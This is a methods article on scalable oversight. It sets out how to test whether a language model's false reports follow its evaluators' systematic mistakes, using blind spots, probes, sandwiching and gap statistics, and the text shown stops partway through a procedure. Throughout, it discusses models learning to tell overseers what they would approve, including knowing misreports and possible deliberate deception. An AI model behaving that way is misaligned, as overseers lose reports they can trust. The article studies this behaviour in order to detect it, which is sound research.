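# Testing whether a model's false reports follow its evaluators' mistakes

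## The question and the competing predictions

Developers train language models largely on judgements of their answers. An evaluator, either a person or a program standing in for one, marks answers good or bad, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. The ground truth is the correct answer, as established by a more reliable source than the evaluator. Evaluators make mistakes, and a model can learn those too. It may then report what its evaluator would believe on questions where it could have given the correct answer.

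Researchers test whether a model's false reports follow its evaluator's mistakes by looking at which questions the model gets wrong. If the model knows the right answers but its false reports still cluster where the evaluator errs, those errors probably shaped the reports. Several other causes can produce a similar cluster, so a test has to compare what each one predicts. This work is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising models whose output people cannot easily check.

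### A faulty program that passes two tests

One problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Programmers count positions from 0, so the function should look at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. A language model wrote a version that looks at positions 1, 3 and 5 instead. This version correctly returns 0 for the list [2, 4] and 1 for [1, 1], but for [5, 8, 7, 1] it returns 1 when the answer should be 12. Someone who tests only the two short lists will judge the program correct.

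Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared this program with a correct one to see whether a model can detect a fault that its output does not reveal. CodeLlama 7B, an open coding model, gave the faulty program the higher probability, and its stated confidence did not favour the correct one either. A follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, reports that a score computed from internal activations (the numbers a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text) did rank the correct program first. The signal is weaker over whole benchmarks, where the best accuracy in choosing the correct program out of four ranged from 41% to 63%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can therefore "know" to varying degrees that a program is faulty, and an experimenter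 needs evidence of this in each case.

Real evaluators do stop after a couple of easy tests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human subjects judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 unit tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Wen and colleagues based a training reward on this habit. A program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34 in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one human's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

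Programs that fail only on complicated inputs are a blind spot for such an evaluator, meaning a describable class of items that the evaluator regularly gets wrong. If a model calls one of these programs correct, and there is independent evidence that the model knows the program fails, its answer is a misreport.

### Why predicting the evaluator pays

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common form of training on judgements, developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human approves of it, and the score it receives in training. Training adjusts the model using only that score, which inherits the weaknesses of the human ratings.

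For mathematics and code, developers often replace the ratings with an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests. These checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

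Suppose a model must report whether a program x is correct, and it earns 1 point if its report matches the evaluator's verdict E and 0 otherwise. A reporter that always tells the truth earns P(E = Y | x) on average, where Y is the true answer. A reporter that always gives the most likely verdict earns the larger of P(E = correct | x) and P(E = faulty | x). Y is one of those two verdicts, so the second reporter never earns less than the first. It earns more only on programs that the evaluator gets wrong more than half the time.

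Suppose the evaluator judges 1,000 programs and always misjudges the 100 that fail only on large inputs. The truthful reporter earns 900 points and the predictor earns 1,000. Now suppose the evaluator instead misjudges each program with probability 0.1. The most likely verdict on each program is the true one, so both reporters give the same answers and earn 900 points on average. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but a false report earns more only when the errors follow a pattern.

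Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors. Random noise depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on the question and the answer, for example on whether the answer contains a certain word. They trained models to add decimal numbers and planted faults in the checker. Moderate random noise mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which a model can put in front of a correct sum, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. These runs show how closely training can follow a learnable error, but they do not show misreporting, because the model trained with the "python" checker seems to have unlearned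 the arithmetic.

Systematic errors are also hard to notice from inside the training process. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), dropping one rule from a verifier changed about 10% of its decisions, and an audit without access to the correct rule could not have found the change.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard statement of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if a planned sequence of actions is carried out, and people approve plans whose forecast looks good. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, and the forecast would still look good. The predictor could hardly forecast that picture without some internal trace of the swap. This trace is latent knowledge, meaning information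 that a model can be shown to have, whether or not it reports it. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on easy scenes, using answers from people who can tell what happened.

Two different reporters would do well in that training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a thief has left a fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

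As long as people label every training scene correctly, both reporters fit the data perfectly, so the data don't favour either one. If the labels contain a systematic mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues estimate roughly that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They expected label errors to be the easier problem and spent most of their effort on the case where both reporters fit equally well.

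If the model's own belief is right, the two reporters disagree exactly when the evaluator is wrong. Questions that the evaluator answers correctly therefore can't reveal which reporter training has produced, no matter how many the test includes. A useful test needs questions that the evaluator gets wrong and that a better source can settle.

Christiano and colleagues considered producing such questions on purpose. A person operates the vault, hides some tampering from the people watching, and labels the scene using what they know about the tampering. A reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher would fail on these scenes. But this test, like every finite test, has limits. A reporter that simulates a far more careful watcher, one who checks for every trick a human could think of, would pass and still give the wrong answer about a trick that no human understands.

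They also count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong, so an honest mistake does not qualify. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a corresponding distinction between a truthful model, which reports what is true, and an honest one, which reports what it believes.

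Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a model that labels code. Their results concern robustly capable models, meaning models that act optimally under any shift in conditions. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such model answers as the evaluator would. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator of the evaluator, but it doesn't have to.

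Real models are not optimal, so the theorems show which way reward pushes a model but not how far it moves. Pretraining can push the other way. Burns and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may already represent the task well, in which case flawed labels can bring out what it knows. In their experiments, the strong models outperformed the weak models that labelled their data.

### A proxy reward with systematic errors

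Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, describes the same situation in terms of reward. R* is the true reward, which is unavailable on hard tasks, and R is the proxy used in training. For example, R* might reward answers that are correct, and R might reward answers that fallible annotators judge correct. If both rewards are either 0 or 1, R − R* is 1 when the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, −1 when it rejects a right one, and 0 otherwise. A model that can predict this difference may learn to give answers that seem correct to overseers instead of its own best guess. Anthropic compares this to a student who knowingly writes flawed answers that a less intelligent teacher will grade highly.

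Anthropic called for testbeds in which researchers can study this under control:

1. Start from a model M and a known reward R*, and add systematic errors to R* on purpose to obtain R.
2. Make sure that M understands the errors, for instance through a system prompt (standing instructions at the head of a conversation) that explains some of them.
3. Train M on R, perhaps together with an oversight technique, such as debate between models or training only on cases where R is very likely right.
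4. Measure M's performance on R*.

The second step is easy to neglect. A model that cannot predict the evaluator's mistakes cannot gain from them, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how a more capable model would behave. The fourth step is not enough to identify misreports. A low score on R* shows that M's answers are wrong, but M may not know the right ones, so an experimenter has to measure M's knowledge separately.

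### Five explanations for a wrong answer

Suppose a trained model gives wrong answers, many of them of a kind the evaluator fails to catch. There are five possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What produces the wrong answer | Where wrong answers should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model cannot work out the right answer | On items that are hard for the model, with no sign of knowledge there |
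| Random noise | Chance, in the labels or in the sampling of answers | Across all items in proportion, and on different items in each run |
| Imitation of the evaluator | The model has learned to predict the verdict | In the blind spot, matching the evaluator's own wrong verdict, including on new items of the same class |
| Selection for approval | Training reinforces wrong answers that happened to pass | Where wrong answers pass and the model already tended to produce them |
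| Deliberate deception | The model gives an answer it holds false in order to mislead | Where the evaluator will not catch it and the falsehood serves some aim |

Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out. If 100 of the 1,000 programs are in the blind spot and a model gives 60 wrong reports, we would expect about 6 of those reports to fall in the blind spot under noise, compared with nearly all of them under consistent imitation.

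Ignorance alone could produce any amount of overlap between a model's false reports and its evaluator's mistakes, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the evaluator too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model's ordinary failures would overlap heavily with that verifier's errors even if the verifier had played no part in training. Overlap is evidence that false reports follow the evaluator's mistakes only after the experimenter has controlled for difficulty and shown that the model knows the correct answers.

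Imitation and selection for approval both predict wrong answers in the evaluator's blind spot. Imitation requires the model to have learned something about the evaluator, while selection only requires that some wrong answers pass and become more frequent as a result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that fits selection. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks and rewarded programs for passing the tests that came with each task, about three on average. A parallel run used about a hundred other tests per task. The small test sets accepted the same wrong programs every time, so the errors did not average out as noise would. They rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger sets rejected, and about 48% of these were actually wrong.

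Yet the rate of these wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first steps of training and did not grow over 400 steps, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training began. The programs matched the weakness of the tests, but there was no sign that the model had learned what the weakness was. Samples from before training are therefore the natural control, because a model that learns to imitate its evaluator's mistakes should give wrong answers that it did not give before. The models in Zhang's study had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained briefly, so larger models or longer runs could behave differently.

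Deliberate deception is the hardest explanation to distinguish from similar ones, because it is a claim about motive. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that can all lead to the best-rewarded behaviour in training. A model may seek influence in deployment or something close to it, such as reward. It may seek something that the influence would bring about. Or it may have a mix of other motives that together happen to produce the same behaviour. A related post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

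We cannot distinguish deception from selection using only wrong answers recorded under one fixed evaluator. The two explanations predict different behavior when the model's information changes. A model that misleads on purpose should answer truthfully where it expects a competent check. It should also answer truthfully in the evaluator's blind spot when a false answer would gain it nothing.

### Probes, AUROC and PGR

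Most of these comparisons require finding out what information the model has, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an answer from the model's internal activations. In a simple version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the experimenter averages the activations separately for correct and faulty programs, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new program by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

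AUROC measures how well such scores separate true items from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For its main comparison, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) computes AUROC only on items where the truth and a flawed label differ. On those items, 1 means the probe follows the truth and 0 means it follows the flawed label.

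Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places a method between a weak floor and a strong ceiling:

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) for strong models trained on a weak model's labels. Their floor is the weak model's own performance, and their ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on the ground truth. Mallen and colleagues apply the formula to AUROC. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a probe that reaches 0.8 has a PGR of 0.75. The measure becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. On one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and every probe had a negative PGR, the lowest being −8.43.

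## Recording the truth, the evaluator's verdict and the model's knowledge

When a model that learned from an evaluator's judgements calls a faulty program correct, the false report could have several causes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know what the evaluator would say about the program and whether the model can detect the fault.

| Evaluator's usual verdict on the faulty program | Evidence that the model knows of the fault | Likely reading of the false report |
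|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | A misreport that matches the evaluator's mistake |
| Correct | No | Possibly a mistake that model and evaluator make for the same reason |
| Faulty | Yes | A misreport that the evaluator would catch, which imitation does not explain |
| Faulty | No | An ordinary mistake |

The test therefore needs three records for every item: the correct answer, the evaluator's verdict, and evidence of what the model knows. Each record should come from a different source. If the same people give the verdicts and settle the truth, the experimenter can't detect their mistakes. A probe trained on the evaluator's labels learns the evaluator's mistakes too, so its output is no longer evidence of what the model knows.

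### Establishing the correct answer

Extra time alone can make one reader a better source than another. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people given five minutes per question answered 48.6% correctly. An earlier estimate for people without a time limit is 93.5%.

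The remaining 6.5% can account for a large share of an evaluator's apparent errors. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 100 of 1,000 yes/no items, and untimed experts independently misjudge 65. The two will disagree on about 152 items, and the experts will be wrong on about 58 of them. More than a third of the evaluator's apparent errors would then be errors in the truth record, so items where the two disagree need another check.

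Executable tests take few resources to run and give the same result every time, but they only cover the inputs someone thought to include. They can also fail correct programs, as the larger test sets in Zhang's study sometimes did.

A constructed task avoids the problem because the experimenter knows the answer in advance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) started from 600 logical arguments and paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not". Because a false sentence might simply sound odd, they built another task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model must judge whether a statement of its final position is true. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path. A classifier that saw only the stated position scored 0.500, no better than guessing. However, such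 tasks look little like the work people want models to do.

Some questions have no correct answer that experts would agree on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers computed the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of score variation that comes from real differences between responses rather than differences between raters. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. All eight factors fell below that, from 0.295 down to 0.087 for "boundaries", which concerned how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system.

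Adding more raters would not have fixed this. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries. Of the 170 responses that a more lenient colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. In interviews, the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. An average of their scores would reflect a standard neither of them holds. The three raters also disagreed more about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than about responses on ADHD.

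A model that sides with one of these psychiatrists is not making a false report. The test should either exclude such items or replace them with narrower questions that have settled answers, such as whether the response states that it comes from an AI. Keeping the original items would also make the record of the model's knowledge unreliable, because *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that common true/false probes cannot represent statements that lack a definite truth value.

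### Recording the evaluator's errors

The most direct way to record evaluator errors is to give people a task that is too hard for them and record their verdicts. Researchers often do this through sandwiching, a design that Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts judge at the end how well they did. For this test, the non-experts supply the verdicts and the experts supply the truth.

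Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people alone averaged 57.2%, the model reached 65.6% at best, and people using the model averaged 75.4%. On QuALITY, the figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Even on the questions where the participants' combined vote had the highest confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims that the model stated convincingly.

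Anyone who reuses this design should consider how skilled the evaluators are and what they learn during the study. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants in each group because that person outscored the model unaided, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Such an evaluator has few weaknesses for the model to exploit. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, but in a longer study this feedback could teach evaluators to avoid the mistakes the experimenter wants to record. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same roles for software development, with a user who can neither fully specify the program they want nor reliably check the result.

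With only one verdict per item, a random mistake looks the same as a systematic one. Suppose each evaluator has a 0.1 probability of misjudging any item by chance. One evaluator will make about 100 mistakes on 1,000 items. If five evaluators judge every item independently, a majority will be wrong on only about 9. Items that most evaluators get wrong are therefore much better candidates for systematic error than items that a single evaluator gets wrong.

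Weaker models can stand in for people when collecting many human verdicts per item would be too expensive. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) classes Burns and colleagues' training of a large model on a small model's labels as a form of sandwiching. But a small model's mistakes may differ from a person's, so results obtained with a weak model as evaluator may not apply to human evaluators. For example, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming the source of a comment biased people's judgements of its logic more than they biased models' judgements.

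A written error rule, like those behind Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, gives the most complete record because the experimenter can work out the verdict on any item, including new ones. But a test based on such a rule only shows whether a model follows that rule, and real evaluators' mistakes may be harder to learn.

### Known weaknesses of human raters

Experimenters who use human evaluators can start from weaknesses that others have measured. For example, people are less likely to notice factual errors in text that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write responses in different tones and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

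| Tone of the responses | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses were the most accurate by the crowdworkers' marks but the least accurate by the researchers' count. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left less to get wrong. Tone therefore affected actual accuracy and the crowdworkers' verdict in opposite directions, which a study can detect only by recording the two separately.

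The evidence on agreeable text is more mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written response that matched the user's views over a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher on average. This preference seems to have a limit, since in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ratings were higher for neutral or affirming responses than for critical ones but fell once the responses became openly flattering.

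The preference also depends on who is rating and what the user has claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare how validating the preferred and rejected responses were in three sets of human ratings. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An experimenter who assumed that people reward agreement would therefore wrongly attribute that blind spot to some groups of raters.

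Raters may also give a model lower ratings for being accurate without giving it higher ones for flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right under this pressure, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. Participants in their user studies found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the default.

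Plausible text misleads raters because they do not keep their criteria separate. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed evaluators mixing up correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and citations, and let well-formed wrong answers pass. Hosking and colleagues showed the same mixing of criteria under controlled conditions by displaying some responses next to the wrong question. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these responses, although the wording was the same and the instructions asked for errors of fact regardless of the question. Asking evaluators for a verdict on one narrow question is therefore safer than inferring that verdict from an overall rating.

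### Why software misses systematic label errors

The labels in existing datasets are human verdicts, and software can find some of the wrong ones. Confident learning, a common method, trains a model on the labels and flags those that the model's predictions contradict. This works if errors are rare or scattered, but if they follow a pattern, the model learns to predict the wrong labels and the method misses them.

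Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how badly the method can fail. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release did not define the categories, so the auditors wrote criteria. Seven student volunteers then inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page the volunteers rejected or were unsure about. The audit found errors in about 10.5% of all labels, and in 31.3% of the pages labelled as letters. Of the pages labelled as letters that belonged in another category, 83.9% were memos.

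Human reviewers found wrong or unsettled labels on 11.8% of the 40,000 test pages. Confident learning estimated the share at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on which of the eleven models it used, and caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. It caught the fewest when it used the most accurate model. Among letters, where errors were most common, it caught 12.3% on average.

Checking only the pages where the model disagrees with the label misses the errors this test needs most, because a model that has learned the evaluator's mistakes will tend to give the same wrong labels. Someone therefore has to review labels by hand against written criteria. Reviewing a sample provides most of the benefit of a full review. Larson and Leach's earlier review of 16,000 pages put the error rate at 8.1%, and the full review later found 9.0% on a comparable count. The full review also uncovered patterns visible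 only across many pages, such as press releases that annotators had split between two categories.

### Showing that the model knows the answer

"Knowing" needs a definition that an experimenter can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each one using information from the model, and count how often a right answer outscores a wrong one:

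K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Two phrasings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten pairs, and a model that ranks the right answer higher in nine of them has K = 0.9. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. The result depends on the source of the scores, which may be the model's output probabilities or a probe on its activations.

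**Answers from before the flawed training** are the simplest evidence. A model that identified a fault before training and denies it afterwards probably once knew about it. But training can destroy knowledge, as it seems to have done in Egashira and colleagues' "python" runs, so the experimenter also needs evidence that the knowledge survived. A correct answer may also have been a guess, which would be right half the time on yes/no questions.

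**Repeated and rephrased questions** reduce the role of luck. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers per question and records the share that are correct. But repetition does not remove a constant bias. Villuri and colleagues tested a small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions. It would have passed any number of repetitions of the questions whose correct answer was yes. An experimenter can detect this bias by asking about both a correct program and a faulty version of it, and concluding that the model knows the answer only if it gets both right.

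Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also fail to reveal what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

**Probes trained on the ground truth** can find such cases, but a probe may score well by detecting cues in an answer's wording rather than the model's knowledge. Villuri and colleagues found that, for free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness in new settings at least as well as probes did. A probe therefore needs to beat a classifier that sees only the text, and it needs to be tested on kinds of items it wasn't trained on.

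A probe may also pick up the model's chosen answer instead of the truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with one 7-billion-parameter model, a fixed probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept. The chosen answer and the truth coincide whenever the model answers truthfully, so a probe fitted only to truthful examples cannot separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends fitting probes to deceptive examples as well, where labelled ones exist. Even a probe that detects a real problem may not show whether the model's answer is true. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that probes detected corrupted steps in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly but gave no information about whether the final answer was right.

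Researchers can also teach the model the relevant facts themselves. One of the criteria for belief in *Telling FIBS* (2026) is that the model did well on training data it could predict only by absorbing the statement as true. Researchers can train a model on invented facts in this way and withhold those facts from the evaluator, which leaves much less doubt about what the model and the evaluator each know.

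### When the output and the probe disagree

Several early studies found that probes judged statements more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some researchers compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at the individual disagreements. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and factual claims, and compared how confident the output and the probe were on each item. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

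- **Confabulation:** the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the output is more accurate on some items and the probe on others.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the quotation marks because they were not claiming any intent.

Only "deception" in this sense is good evidence of a misreport, and it was rare. It appeared in significant numbers only in CREAK, a set of factual claims written by crowdworkers, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On the science questions, averaging GPT-J's output with its probe gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the output alone and 88.6% for the probe alone, so each contained some information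 that the other didn't.

Later work has traced part of the gap to how a model's output scores are turned into an answer. In Villuri and colleagues' study, for the model that always said "yes", a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the scores the model gave "yes" and "no" before answering contained most of the same information, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the "yes" score was always higher. Fitting a new cut-off for that difference on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

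This helps to sort cases where a model's answers look uninformative. If the difference in output scores ranks items well, the model is biased towards one answer. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has information that its output scores don't reflect. If neither does, there is no sign of knowledge. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were 50.4% correct, about what a constant "yes" would score on a balanced set. Some of the "deception" there may have been this kind of bias, and Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the result.

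A bias towards "yes" is particularly misleading because it produces false reports on every faulty program that the evaluator accepts. The test should therefore include correct programs that the evaluator rejects. A model that follows the evaluator will reject those too, while a model with a "yes" bias will accept them.

Probes still help where models are confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared them with methods that use only a model's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the output methods had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 and the probes 0.80 to 0.94. On more ordinary questions, the two performed about equally well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) limited the comparison to the half of the items on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, 39% of those confident answers were wrong, and the probes' AUROC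 exceeded that of the models' own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe. This advantage is useful because human evaluators are also likely to be wrong about common misconceptions.

### What to record for each item

- **Class:** whether the item belongs to the suspected blind spot, decided before anyone looks at the model's reports.
- **Correct answer:** the answer, its source, the written criterion behind it, and the result of a further check if the evaluator disagrees.
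- **Verdicts:** every evaluator's verdict separately, not just the average, along with the time limit and tools they had. For a written rule, the verdict it implies.
- **Earlier answers:** the model's answers before the flawed training, over several samples and wordings, including a matched item with the opposite answer.
- **Output scores:** the model's scores for each possible answer before and after training, so that a general bias is visible.
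- **Probe score:** from a probe that did not train on this item or on the evaluator's labels, next to the score of a classifier that sees only the text.
- **Difficulty:** how hard the item is for the model, since difficulty alone can make its errors overlap with the evaluator's.
- **Final report:** what the model says after training, with the exact prompt.

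## Measuring whether misreports follow evaluator errors

Once every item has a correct answer and an evaluator's verdict, an experimenter can separate the items the evaluator got right from those it got wrong. The basic measurement is how much more often the model errs on the items the evaluator got wrong than on those it got right. The experimenter then checks whether that difference grows when the model trains on the evaluator's verdicts.

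This section uses an invented example throughout. A model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a program is correct. The evaluator gets 800 of them right and 200 wrong. The model then trains on the evaluator's verdicts on other questions of the same kind and answers the original 1,000 again.

### Two error rates and the gap between them

| Invented example | Evaluator right (800 items) | Evaluator wrong (200 items) | All items |
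|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors before training | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 120 (12.0%) |
| Model's errors after training | 64 (8%) | 90 (45%) | 154 (15.4%) |

The test uses two conditional error rates, and their difference is the gap:

e_wrong = model's errors on items the evaluator got wrong / number of those items

e_right = model's errors on items the evaluator got right / number of those items

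gap = e_wrong − e_right

If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the evaluator's, the gap between the two rates would be near zero. In the example, the gap grows by 27 percentage points during training, from 10 to 37.

Simpler measures, such as accuracy and agreement with the evaluator, can mislead. The model's accuracy falls from 88.0% to 84.6% after training, but this could mean only that training damaged it. Its agreement with the evaluator rises from 76.0% to 82.6%, but agreement also rises when a model improves. A model that answered every question correctly would agree with this evaluator 80.0% of the time, more than the example model did before training. Agreement exceeds the evaluator's accuracy only when the model shares more errors with the evaluator than it makes alone. This is true of the example model after training, when it shares 90 errors with the evaluator and makes 64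 alone.

Even a model that has learned all of the evaluator's systematic errors may not reach an e_wrong of 100%, because some of the evaluator's mistakes may follow no rule. Suppose 80 of the evaluator's 200 mistakes were slips of this kind. The model would then be wrong on only the other 120, for an e_wrong of 60%. An e_wrong of 45% would be three quarters of that maximum.

### Which answers changed

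To count misreports and not just errors, the experimenter should also compute error rates on only the items that the model answered correctly before training. Of the 800 items, the example model answered 720 correctly before training and got 22 of those wrong afterward (3.1%). Of the 200 items, it answered 160 correctly before training and got 56 of those wrong afterward (35.0%).

Lucky guesses cannot explain all 56 new errors. If all 40 of the model's earlier errors on these items came from 50/50 guesses, about 40 of its 160 correct answers would have been lucky guesses too. Guessing again on those 40 would produce about 20 new errors.

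Training fixed 38 of the 80 earlier errors where the evaluator was right, but only 6 of the 40 where the evaluator was wrong. The model's answers therefore moved towards the evaluator's verdict in both groups.

Some answers change whenever a model is retrained. In the appendix to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on a different random subset of the data flipped about 11% of predictions on questions with two possible answers. In the invented example, 122 of 1,000 answers changed, or about 12%. If those changes had been spread evenly, about 24 would have been on the evaluator's 200 mistakes. Instead, 62 were, and 56 of those went from right to wrong.

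The change in the gap measures the effect of the evaluator's verdicts only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. It might not have, because any further training could do more harm on some items than on others. Training a second copy of the model on the same questions with correct labels provides a control. If the control's gap went from 10 to 12 points, the evaluator's mistakes would account for about 25 points of the 27-point change.

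### Confidence intervals

The gap is a difference between two proportions from separate sets of items, so its standard error is

SE(gap) = √[ e_wrong(1 − e_wrong)/n_wrong + e_right(1 − e_right)/n_right ]

where n_wrong and n_right are the numbers of items the evaluator got wrong and right. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. In the example, the interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 16 points before training and from about 30 to 44 points after.

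For the change in the gap, the experimenter should compare each item with itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, because both tend to find the same questions hard and pairing removes that shared variation. The steps are:

1. Score each item 1 if the model became wrong, −1 if it became right, and 0 if nothing changed.
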